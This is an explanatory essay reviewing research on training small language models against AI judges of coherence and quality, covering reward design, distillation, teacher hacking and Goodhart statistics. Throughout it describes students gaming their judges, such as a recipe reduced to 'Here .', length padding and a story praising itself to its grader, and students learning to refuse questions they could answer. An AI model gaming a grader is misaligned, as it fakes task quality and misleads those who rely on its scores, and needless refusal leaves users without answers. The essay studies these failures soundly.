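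One judge scored the whole recipe and gave every word the same reward. Another scored windows of three to six sentences, and each word received the reward for its own sentence. The student trained on whole-recipe scores did worse than the untrained baseline on most automatic measures, while the student trained on sentence-level scores beat the baseline on all of them. This is consistent with the problem of shared advantages, since sentence-level scores don't reward a bad step for appearing in a good recipe.

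The student in the human evaluation was also rewarded for matching the wording of the reference recipe. Judges compared 100 pairs of recipes and preferred the order of steps in this student's version 45% of the time, against 38% for the baseline, and the rest were ties. However, a student trained only to match the reference's individual words did just as well on step order (41% against 40%), so the evidence that the coherence reward itself helped is modest.

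The judge was also limited in how well it could assess the order of steps. For example, one recipe called for a pre-baked pie shell, but the student still wrote a step for putting the pie in the oven because pies are usually baked.

The student quickly exploited the judge when it trained on the reward alone. For example, its entire recipe for chili grits was "Here ." Bosselut and colleagues prevented this by also continuing to train the student on next-word prediction.

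In *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave a network the first five sentences of a hotel or business review and had it write the next five. A coherence model scored how well the whole continuation fitted the opening, and a cohesion model scored each pair of neighbouring sentences. The researchers trained both models to score real text above flawed text, which they made by attaching the wrong continuation, shuffling its parts, or both.

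The reward was the judge's score for the student's text minus its average score for those artificial failures. Unlike subtracting a group average, this gives a student that reliably beats shuffled text a positive reward for nearly everything it writes.

Human raters preferred the trained student's hotel reviews for coherence 37.2% of the time and the untrained student's 31.8%. For cohesion, the figures were 36.4% and 30.5%. These figures exclude raters who chose the student's text over human writing more than 40% of the time, because the researchers suspected they weren't taking the task seriously. With everyone included, the coherence figures were 39.3% and 37.6%, and the untrained student was slightly ahead on cohesion. The exclusions may have been justified, but the result is weak because it depends on them.

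The coherence judges in both projects ignored word order within a sentence, so a student could have scrambled the words in every sentence without losing any coherence reward. Both teams kept training on real text, which discouraged scrambling, and the score from Cho and colleagues' cohesion judge did depend on word order.

### A reward model built from human rankings

*BabyStories* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a design closer to modern RLHF. The team pretrained 125-million- and 774-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by early adolescence. Two graduate students then made 100 choices, each time picking the best and worst of four short stories. Each choice produced five comparisons, since the best story beats the other three and the middle two beat the worst. The resulting 500 pairs were used to train a reward model of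 general story quality, with coherence among the criteria, and both GPT-2 models were then trained on its scores with PPO.

Another graduate student rated stories for 100 new prompts on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Student | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency with the opening | Plot coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before | 7.84 | 6.11 | 3.49 | 1.94 |
| Small, after | 6.82 | 5.66 | 3.37 | 1.89 |
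| Large, before | 7.65 | 6.23 | 3.94 | 2.35 |
| Large, after | 7.62 | 6.21 | 4.48 | 2.87 |

The large student improved on the two measures closest to coherence, while the small one got worse at grammar and creativity and tended to write long, repetitive stories. In a story about a trip to an aquarium, it kept repeating "we are going to be able to help each other".

Zhao and colleagues suggest that only larger models may benefit from this training. That could be right, but the experiment used only two model sizes, one rater and a reward model trained on very few comparisons. The large student's gain in plot coherence was also only weakly significant (*p* < 0.1), and its score was still low, at 2.87 out of 10.

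### Once Upon a Time

*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to jco's proposal. A language model judged the student's stories on three criteria, one of which was coherence, and the researchers varied how much pretraining the student had.

The student used the GPT-2-small architecture. Mayer Martins and colleagues pretrained it on text that included children's speech, film subtitles, books and simple encyclopedia articles, saving copies after 20, 50, 90, 200, 500 and 900 million words. Each copy then went through the same reinforcement learning, in which it wrote stories of up to 90 tokens, all continuing the same fairy-tale opening about "a faraway land".

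The teacher was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It scored every story directly, without a separate reward model, giving 0 to 3 points each for readability, narrative coherence and creativity. A coherence score of 0 meant no story, 1 a confusing story with no logical flow, 2 a mostly coherent story that wasn't cut off, and 3 a coherent and logically structured story.

The reward was

*R* = [(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃)/9 + 0.4 × *L*/100] / 1.4 + *r*_KL,

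where *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the teacher's three scores and *L* is the length of the story. The last term is a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained copy.

In this formula, about 28 extra words count as much as one extra point from the teacher. Going from 25 words to 80 gains the student nearly as much as two more points from the teacher, whatever the added words are.

Each copy wrote 331,200 stories in batches of 360, and PPO updated it after each batch. The results depended heavily on the amount of pretraining. The copies pretrained on 90 and 200 million words improved most. The copy pretrained on 900 million improved less, but it ended with the highest scores and the shortest stories.

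The copy pretrained on 20 million words failed. Its stories became longer, but the teacher's scores stayed near zero apart from a small gain in creativity. This looks like a partial cold start. When nearly every story scores zero, the teacher's part of the reward hardly varies, so length is the main thing the student can still improve. Mayer Martins and colleagues put the minimum for useful training between 20 and 50 million words, and describe length as a shortcut that the less pretrained copies relied on more.

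That minimum is probably specific to this setup. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, pretrained a small model on 70 million tokens and then rewarded it when another model could answer questions from its summaries. Neither this model nor a fully pretrained one got better at grammar. When they penalised length instead of rewarding it, the student began leaving out words like "the" and "of". Their reward measured successful communication, not coherence, but length influenced the student's style in both experiments.

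The main conclusion of *Once Upon a Time* is that one million words of interactive learning were as effective as 410 million words of pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the copy pretrained on 90 million words averaged 2.3 points in the teacher's scores, more than the copy pretrained on 500 million words had averaged before reinforcement learning.

The one million words include only the text given to the student. The student also wrote about 20 million words of its own and learned from a teacher trained on far more text than any of the copies. Although the method reduced the amount of text the student had to be given, it did not save computation. Reinforcement learning took 20 GPU hours per copy, while pretraining on all 900 million words took less than 10.

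### Whether the stories improved

The main weakness of this result is that the same teacher gave the reward and measured the improvement, so we can't tell from the rising scores whether the student learned to write better or to exploit the reward.

Mayer Martins and colleagues report no human ratings of the finished stories and acknowledge that such ratings would strengthen the work. Earlier, the developers had picked the largest of three Llama models as the teacher because its scores best matched their own impressions, and had refined the instructions to discourage shortcuts. These steps make the teacher more believable at the start of training, but they can't show whether it was still reliable after hundreds of updates.

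*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,133 sets of four stories, where people had chosen or confirmed the best story in each set. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct picked that story 24.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the sets where coherence made the main difference, its accuracy was 22.3%. Most of the stories came from strong models and were probably all fairly readable, so the test was harder than telling a broken story from a passable one. The results still suggest that Llama's scores would become less useful as a student's stories got better.

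The appendix of *Once Upon a Time* includes sample stories. Early in training, the copy with 90 million words wrote of "a descend-weller repwined feast", and the teacher gave the story three zeros. A random sample from the last third of training contains more recognisable English, such as "She kept pieces of the discussion, and she heard her dear face." The teacher gave it 2 for coherence, meaning mostly coherent, which is a generous score for a story with no discernible plot.

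The same copy's highest-scoring story has a moon that "was not frightened of telling her story" and stops mid-sentence shortly after a dragon appears. It also got 2 for coherence, even though the instructions reserved that score for stories that weren't cut off.

The highest-scoring story from the copy with 900 million words got full marks for coherence and creativity. It is mostly about how good a story it is, and describes "something inexpressibly a story that made a great deal of sense". The researchers point out that the story appeals directly to the grader.

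That story was number 8,821 of 331,200, within the first 3% of training. The student probably produced this trick by chance rather than learning it, much as Wei Dai had imagined a model sampling a bad answer that scores well. The two random samples from later in training don't repeat it. The top story out of hundreds of thousands is also a poor guide to the rest, because picking the highest score also selects for the judge's mistakes.

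The best evidence of a real improvement comes from entity tracking, a test that the teacher didn't grade. It measures whether a model can work out where things are after a series of described events. After reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1% for the copy trained on 900 million words. Writing a coherent story requires keeping track of its characters and objects, so one would hope to see this skill improve.

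The 2.8-point gain is small, though, and it was the largest among about a dozen measures, most of which barely changed. A separate model pretrained on one billion words without reinforcement learning scored 31.5%, so differences of about a point can arise without any coherence reward. Each copy was trained only once, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

### Newer judges of stories

Later projects have built better judges and relied more on people to check them. In *StoryAlign*, the best existing judge, GPT-4o, picked the preferred story 66.3% of the time. Xia and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Some pairs matched a human story with a version that a language model had deliberately damaged, for example by changing the ending. The trained model picked the preferred story 75.0% of the time overall and 77.5% of the time where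 coherence mattered most.

They used this reward model to choose the best of 16 finished stories, not to train a student. This is an easier task for a reward model, because the stories come from a model that has never adapted to its scores.

Li and colleagues trained a student. Their judge compares two continuations of a story, writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, and picks one. It agreed with professional screenwriters 68.3% of the time. An ordinary reward model of the same size, which only outputs a number, agreed 54.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

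Since this judge compares pairs and GRPO needs a score for each story, the researchers picked one story in each group at random as a reference. Every other story got +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. This takes only one comparison per story, but if the reference is the best or worst of the group, all the others get the same score and the student learns nothing about which of them is better.

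The student was a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model, with extra pretraining on stories and further training on example continuations. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred its stories after reinforcement learning to its earlier ones 72.4% of the time, preferred the earlier ones 17.5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. They also preferred the student's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1% of the time.

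This is much stronger evidence than the teacher's own scores in *Once Upon a Time*, because the annotators who measured the improvement didn't contribute to the reward. But it doesn't isolate coherence, because both the judge and the annotators assessed the stories as a whole.

Li and colleagues also trained a second student in the same way, but with the ordinary reward model instead. People preferred the first student's stories 62.7% of the time, so the choice of reward model made a clear difference.

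## What a judge can and cannot teach

People preferred the stories that Li and colleagues' student wrote after training against a judge, so a score can make a student write better. The commenter who predicted that jco's student would attack the teacher with gibberish also asked where any improvement was supposed to come from. The source of improvement limits what this kind of training can teach and for how long.

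### Where improvement comes from

The commenter began with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. It improves by searching many moves ahead in a simulator that applies the rules perfectly, then training its network to immediately pick the moves that the search took a long time to find. The rules fully define Go, so more search keeps revealing more about the game.

Similarly, a language model can work through a question at length and then train to give the final answer straight away, which is a form of self-distillation. It learns no new facts about the world, but it gets faster at reaching conclusions it could already reach.

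The student in jco's proposal seems to have neither advantage. The argument against it runs roughly as follows:

1. Training improves a model only by giving it new information or by compressing a long computation into a shorter one.
2. The teacher's scores contain no information about the world that the teacher lacks.
3. The teacher does no long computation that the student could learn to shorten.
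4. So the student has no source of improvement, and more training will only find text that the teacher overrates.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true, but it shows only that the student can't learn facts the teacher hasn't learned. A student with random weights has no knowledge, so almost everything the teacher has learned would be new to it. How much the student can learn depends on how much of that knowledge a score can convey.

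The third premise is the weakest, because the long computation can come from the student. jco replied that the student searches by writing many texts, the judge picks out the good ones, and training makes the student more likely to write such texts on the first attempt. AlphaZero's training compresses search in much the same way, except that its games are judged by the rules, which can't be wrong. So the conclusion is too strong, but faul_sname's more modest condition still holds. The student must sometimes write good texts, and the judge must recognise them.

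jco also suggested that the teacher could produce new data, as when OpenAI trained version 3 of its speech recogniser Whisper largely on transcripts by version 2. The commenter answered that version 2 had transcribed real recordings, so its transcripts brought in information from outside both models. A score for an invented story brings in nothing of the kind.

### Judging and writing

faul_sname also thought that a model could keep improving as long as recognising a good output was easier than producing one. Some arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose that one in twenty of a student's stories is coherent, and that the judge accepts 90% of coherent stories and 10% of incoherent ones. Out of 1,000 stories, it accepts 45 coherent ones and 95 incoherent ones. If the student then learns to write only stories like the accepted ones, its share of coherent stories rises from 5% to 32%, although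 nobody has shown it a better story than its own.

The result of a second round depends on whether the judge's mistakes are random. If they are, the judge will reject most incoherent stories, and the share of coherent ones will rise to 81%. But if the judge always accepts the same kinds of incoherent story, it will accept everything the student now writes, and the share will stay at 32%. A student that never writes a coherent story gains nothing in either case. Something close to this probably happened to Mayer Martins and colleagues' least pretrained copy.

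There is good evidence that models can often judge answers they can't yet produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to tell whether a proposed answer was right before they learned to give the answer. Judging likely comes first because it requires one yes-or-no choice rather than a series of correct tokens.

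In the same experiment, researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version. The models then gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A judge like that would reward a student for the old answer, even though the judge would no longer give it.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from two others: some problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find, and people can recognise great prose that they couldn't write. Coherence seems closest to the prose case, which they didn't test. The gap for coherence may also be small, or models may even be better at writing coherently than at judging coherence. Current models write coherent paragraphs easily, yet one of the models that de Langis and colleagues tested gave contradictory stories almost the same ratings as consistent ones.

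The gap isn't universal for other tasks either. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that it depends on how hard the problem is and how capable the answering and checking models are. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model failed to improve through its own feedback, which often turned right answers into wrong ones. Models with 12 billion or more parameters came closer to the results of training with known answers. A 4-billion-parameter model got better at logic puzzles with two or three characters but couldn't give itself useful feedback on puzzles with six to eight.

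jco's teacher is a separate and much stronger model, so it should be well ahead of the student at the start. Its lead shrinks as the student improves, because the remaining differences between the student's texts become harder to judge.

### How long the gains last

The commenter accepted that such gains were real but said they had always run out after two or three rounds of training. By then, a model that judges its own outputs has learned to produce only those it rates as good, and it can no longer distinguish the better ones.

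Later experiments mostly support this, although the number of rounds varies. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of such training on maths problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One copy of the model wrote questions and another answered them, and the second copy's most frequent answer to each question was used as the answer key. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9.

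Wang and colleagues also trained a small language model on the text from each round and measured how much worse it predicted the text from the next. By round 3 this gap had fallen to zero, which suggests that the new questions and answers contained nothing new to learn.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own text for ten generations, in English, German and Turkish. They measured compositionality, or how regularly the meaning of an expression follows from its parts. Without filtering, compositionality rose at first and then fell. Filtering the text at random didn't prevent the fall, but filtering it by how well it served a task did. This fits the commenter's view that lasting improvement needs information from outside the model.

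However, a decline doesn't prove that the student has fooled a judge. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs and rewarded it according to whether an automatic grader marked each program correct. The model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and was close to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but success rates also rose and then collapsed in shorter runs with several random seeds. If the model had been exploiting the grader, its score would have stayed high. Lin thinks that training narrowed the model's outputs until it lost much of its general ability to write code.

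Some evidence points the other way. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write instructions for itself and respond to them, while a reward model scored the responses. Some runs degenerated. With one reward model, the student answered most requests in Python, even when code was clearly no help. The researchers then added a second score, for which the original model checked each exchange against seven quality criteria. They found that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely".

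That phrase describes stability rather than endless improvement. The trained model won 40.6% of its comparisons with the original. Because ties count separately, the original would win about a third of comparisons against itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions reached 40.9%. The main reward model had also learned from outside data, so the student wasn't improving on its own knowledge alone.

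A general limit of two or three rounds is therefore too exact, but the experiments suggest that gains from self-judgement level off quickly and that a system needs outside information to improve much further. A separate teacher can provide that information, so the next question is how much of the teacher's knowledge the student learns.

### A judge's knowledge and its blind spots

Yue and Vance (2026) report the most thorough measurement in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In their 814 training runs, the judges assessed the correctness of short factual answers, not coherence.

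The students were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On each question, the student got 1 point for an answer that the grader accepted, 0 for one that it rejected, and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". With an accurate grader, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the student is more likely than not to be right. Each run trained the student on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

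Yue and Vance compared several graders: an answer key, five small language models of roughly the students' size, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model. The small judges saw only the question and the proposed answer. The researchers also tested one of these judges with the correct answer in its prompt.

At their normal setting, the small judges were too lenient to teach the students when to abstain. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the Qwen judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only the 35% or so of the untrained student's answers that it was most confident about.

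#### Knowledge of single answers

Yue and Vance tested whether a grader's knowledge carried over to new questions by comparing each trained student with a simple baseline. In the baseline, the untrained student answers each question 32 times and abstains where its answers agree least, as often as the trained student abstains. On a scale from 0 to 100, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the baseline. Sonnet's students scored 0.3 points above it, and students of the judge that saw the correct answers scored 1.0 above, but neither gain could be distinguished from zero.

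So training had mainly taught the students to do in one attempt what they could already do with 32 attempts and a vote. This is the compression of computation that the commenter described. It is useful, but it required no knowledge from the grader.

The researchers then measured how often training corrected or spoiled an answer, and subtracted the same figure for students trained without an outside grader. The difference was largest for the judge that saw the correct answers, at 1.2 points, followed by Sonnet at 0.8 and the answer key at 0.4. Training with a grader's knowledge therefore corrected about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

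The judges' mistakes about single answers didn't spread much to new questions either. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. This is because a reward can only select among answers the student already gives, and learning which answer to give to one question has little effect on how the student answers others.

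#### Doubts about a kind of question

The judges' low confidence about whole categories spread much further. Of the 750 training questions in one set, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. The judge had fairly good knowledge of the subject. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the strict setting required more than 0.98.

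After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other capitals of former states that it had previously named correctly, although none of them had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries such as Kazakhstan. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had withheld, so training hadn't erased the answers.

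To check that the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied the rejections of another judge, a Mistral model. They set the grader's verdicts on the twelve answers by hand and changed nothing else.

| Correct former-state answers rejected in training | New former-state capitals that Llama refused | New former-state capitals that Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
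| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Llama refused 31% even when the grader accepted all twelve, probably because this grader was strict about everything else. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, changing the twelve verdicts from accept to reject raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%.

The students also exaggerated differences in how often their judges rejected answers on different topics. When Llama named the right capital, one strict judge turned the answer down 84% of the time for former states but only 46% of the time for present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama's refusal rates were 89% and 5%, which is close to a rule of refusing questions about former states and answering those about present-day ones.

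Ordinary monitoring wouldn't reveal this. Students of the strict judges withheld known answers in different places than students of a grader that rejected answers at random, but they withheld about as many overall.

A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges rejected the same answers. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and students trained on the vote refused 85% of the new capitals for Qwen and 95% for Llama.

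#### The student as its own grader

Since the grader's knowledge added so little, Yue and Vance tried a grader with none. The untrained student attempted every training question 32 times, and an answer that came up 20 times or more became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

Students trained this way scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key. They refused to answer 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals, far fewer than the strict judges' students. In one of the six combinations of student and question set, Qwen was often confidently wrong and ended up 3.4 points behind. Choosing a suitable threshold therefore requires some questions with known answers.

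The student's own vote has no obvious equivalent for coherence, because thirty-two stories written from the same prompt have no common answer.

#### What may carry over to coherence

Yue and Vance didn't train students on open-ended writing. They checked how two judges scored responses to requests that a model might refuse, but stopped there because the judges' rejections didn't cluster by category. In their main runs, they also kept the students close to the untrained models. Without that constraint, many more of the students' answers changed.

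One of their results bears directly on coherence. When a grader rewarded long answers, the students gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A student can apply a preference for a certain form to any question, whereas a correct fact usually answers only one question.

Much of coherence is form in this sense. Putting events in a sensible order and making clear what each pronoun refers to are habits that a student can use in any story, so a judge can probably teach coherence better than facts. But the student can also carry the judge's errors into any story. If the judge marks down most stories with flashbacks, the student may stop writing flashbacks, and if it overrates connecting words such as "therefore", the student may use them everywhere.

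### Scores and next-token probabilities

A score conveys only a small part of what a teacher could teach. A whole-number score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per text, and only if all ten scores are equally common. If the teacher gives half the texts a 7, a quarter a 6 and a quarter an 8, a score carries 1.5 bits. An average such as 7.1 can carry more because it isn't limited to ten values.

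Even a long training run conveys little information through the teacher's scores. In *Once Upon a Time*, the teacher gives each story three scores on four-level scales, which carry at most 6 bits per story, or about 250 kilobytes for all the stories one student wrote.

The teacher conveys much more information by writing a story than by scoring one. A token that it produces with probability 0.2 carries log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, so a story of 100 such tokens carries about 230 bits, some 70 times the most that a ten-point score can carry. If the student can also use the probabilities that the teacher gives to every other possible token, each position in the text supplies up to 50,000 numbers.

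In direct distillation, the teacher writes a text, both models assign probabilities to the possible tokens at each position, and the training algorithm changes the student's weights to reduce the difference. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) gives the standard loss as the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's, summed over all positions in the text. A version that needs less compute ignores the other probabilities and trains the student to predict the tokens that the teacher wrote, as in pretraining.

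The student can also write the text itself while the teacher supplies the probabilities, a method called on-policy distillation. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) shows that this can be done as reinforcement learning with a separate reward for every token, ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the teacher's probability for that token and *q* is the student's. If the student writes "boiling" with a probability of 0.35 and the teacher's probability is 0.7, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. If it writes "purple" with a probability of 0.1 and the teacher's is 0.001, the reward is −4.6. A coherence score gives the whole text a single reward, so a good opening is rewarded no more than the muddled ending that follows it.

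Storing and moving all these probabilities takes a lot of memory and bandwidth. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many systems therefore use only the probability of the token the student wrote, or those of a few likely alternatives. The number of tokens also overstates how much the student learns. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that different tokens may change the weights in nearly the same way, while other changes reflect quirks of a single text. The advantage over a score is still likely to be large.

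The commenter suggested distillation as an alternative to jco's scheme, and jco agreed that it would be easier. It is the better choice for an untrained student. If the teacher writes the texts, the student gets a useful correction at every token from the first step and doesn't have to produce a coherent sentence by chance before it can learn.

Training on scores could in principle make the student a better writer than its teacher, if the teacher can recognise better stories than it can write. Distillation trains the student to write like the teacher, so at best the student can roughly match it. Scores are also easier to obtain, since a developer can ask any chatbot for one, while distillation from full probabilities requires access to them and usually a shared list of tokens.

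### Exploiting a teacher by imitation

Distillation doesn't entirely remove the danger of exploitation, because the teacher's probabilities are imperfect too. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) looked for what they call teacher hacking, where a student gets closer to its teacher while getting further from the truth.

To measure it, the researchers used a third model, the oracle, as a stand-in for the truth. The oracle had 3 billion parameters, the teacher 800 million and the student 250 million. Both the teacher and the student first trained on a limited set of responses written by the oracle. The student then learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities, without further input from the oracle. Throughout this second stage, the researchers measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on prompts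 not used in training.

In the main experiment, the teacher wrote one summary for each of 200,000 news articles, and the student trained on this fixed collection 50 times over. The student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, so the later training made it worse.

This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also get worse at matching the teacher on new prompts. Tiapkin and colleagues found similar results for translation and instruction following, but they saw ordinary overfitting when they used a much smaller student with the same teacher.

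Having either the teacher or the student write new responses for every batch prevented the hacking, and the student kept getting closer to both the teacher and the oracle. When the student wrote 10% of the text anew and the rest came from the fixed collection, the distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising. With 50% new text, the hacking disappeared. Stopping after one to three passes through the fixed collection also avoided it.

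The student also did better on summaries and instructions when the fixed collection was more varied, with one response to each of many prompts instead of several responses to each of fewer prompts. This made almost no difference for translation, perhaps because the sentences were already short and similar.

Fresh text alone can't protect a student that trains on a coherence score, since that student already writes new text for every update. In distillation, the loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so a perfectly distilled student writes no better or worse than its teacher. Training on a coherence score instead gives the highest reward to whatever text the judge scores highest, which may be text the teacher would almost never write.

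## Why more training finds the judge's errors

Any judge's score can be split into two parts:

score = quality + error.

The judge's error on a text is the amount by which it overrates the text, and is negative when it underrates it. Even if these errors average to zero over the student's ordinary outputs, training rewards the outputs that score high, and a text can score high because it is good or because the judge overrates it. High-scoring texts therefore tend to have positive errors, much as the person who comes top in an exam was probably a bit lucky as well as able.

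### The best of a hundred

The simplest way to select for a score is best-of-*n* sampling. The student writes *n* texts for the same prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the student's weights.

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 100 draws from this distribution averages 2.51, according to a table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The score is the sum of quality and error, so their variances add and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The best score out of 100 therefore averages 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55.

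Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove how such a score divides between its two parts. If both have a mean of zero, a text with score *s* has an expected quality of

*s* × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

With equal variances, half of the 3.55 is quality and half is error, about 1.77 each. Other judges divide it differently:

| Standard deviation of the error | Best score of 100 | Quality of that text | Error on that text |
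|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

The student trained on the worst judge in the table gets the highest score and produces the worst text, so a high reward during training is not evidence that the judge is good.

Quality still improves in every row, and more selection improves it further. With equal variances, going from 10 samples to 100 raises the expected quality from 1.09 to 1.77. So this argument explains why scores exaggerate progress, but not why quality would ever fall.

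### When large errors are common

The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Under a standard normal distribution, this happens very quickly. An error above 5 occurs about three times in ten million, and an error above 10 practically never occurs.

Now suppose quality stays as it was, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*². The minimum of 1 doesn't matter, since it raises every score equally. The judge now overrates one text in a hundred by more than 10, and one in ten thousand by more than 100. Texts almost never score above 10 because of their quality, so nearly all texts with such scores have a large error. Because error is independent of quality, those texts are about as good as any others.

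The next table shows the average quality of the texts that survive when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring ones:

| Share of texts kept | Average quality, normal error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 4.6% | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 0.21 |
| 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.02 |

With the second kind of error, mild selection helps and strict selection takes nearly all the gain away again.

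A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves in general that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the texts that reach the required score returns to the average of all texts as that score rises. If extreme errors become rare fast enough, as they do with a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of those texts rises without limit instead.

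They also looked at real reward models, which judged general quality. A small model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did the scores that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave to 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret because of an outlier. These results are reassuring for pretrained students and somewhat less so for a student like jco's. However, they show the distribution of scores rather than errors, and 16,000 samples would probably miss an error that occurs once in a million texts.

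In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post, one reader asked why anyone should expect error to have a heavier tail than quality. The commenter who replied had no measurements either, but said that students trained by reinforcement learning often exploit flawed rewards to reach very high values. The commenter also allowed that errors might stay smaller than differences in quality if the reward model were as capable as the student and kept learning from new data.

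A coherence score from 1 to 10 can't have a heavy tail, because no text can be overrated by more than 9 points. A student can still settle on bad texts that get a 10. Reward models trained on comparisons usually have no maximum score.

### How far selection moves the student

To compare different amounts of selection, researchers use the KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-*n* it can be calculated directly. Take one output and let *u* be the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower. If that output is to win, the other *n* − 1 samples must all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners,

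ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of ln *u*).

Among the winners, ln *u* averages −1/*n*, so the divergence is

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 100 this comes to 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. It grows slowly:

| Number of samples | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model can produce only two outputs, each half the time, selection can at most make it always produce the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* is. The formula is close to exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the samples, as is the case for most stories.

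Best-of-*n* multiplies an output's probability by at most *n*. If the base model writes some exploit once in a million texts, best-of-100 returns it at most once in ten thousand.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the student the last one produced. If the exploit's probability rose by 10% per update, it would go from one in a million to one in ten in about 120 updates. The student has to sample the exploit first, but long training runs provide many chances. Each student model that Mayer Martins and colleagues trained wrote 331,200 stories, enough for a 28% chance of producing a one-in-a-million text at least once, even if training had never made it more likely.

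Reinforcement learning can therefore move a student much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* can with the same computation. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022) reports that, on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically move a student about 10 nats before true quality started to fall. Best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 samples per answer to move it that far.

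### The rise and fall of quality

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how quality changes as selection increases. They needed far more quality ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. It produced 100,000 labels by comparing pairs of responses, which were written to follow a wide range of instructions. They kept a tenth of the labels for testing and trained judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The students were GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. All the judges, including the gold judge, rated general quality, not coherence.

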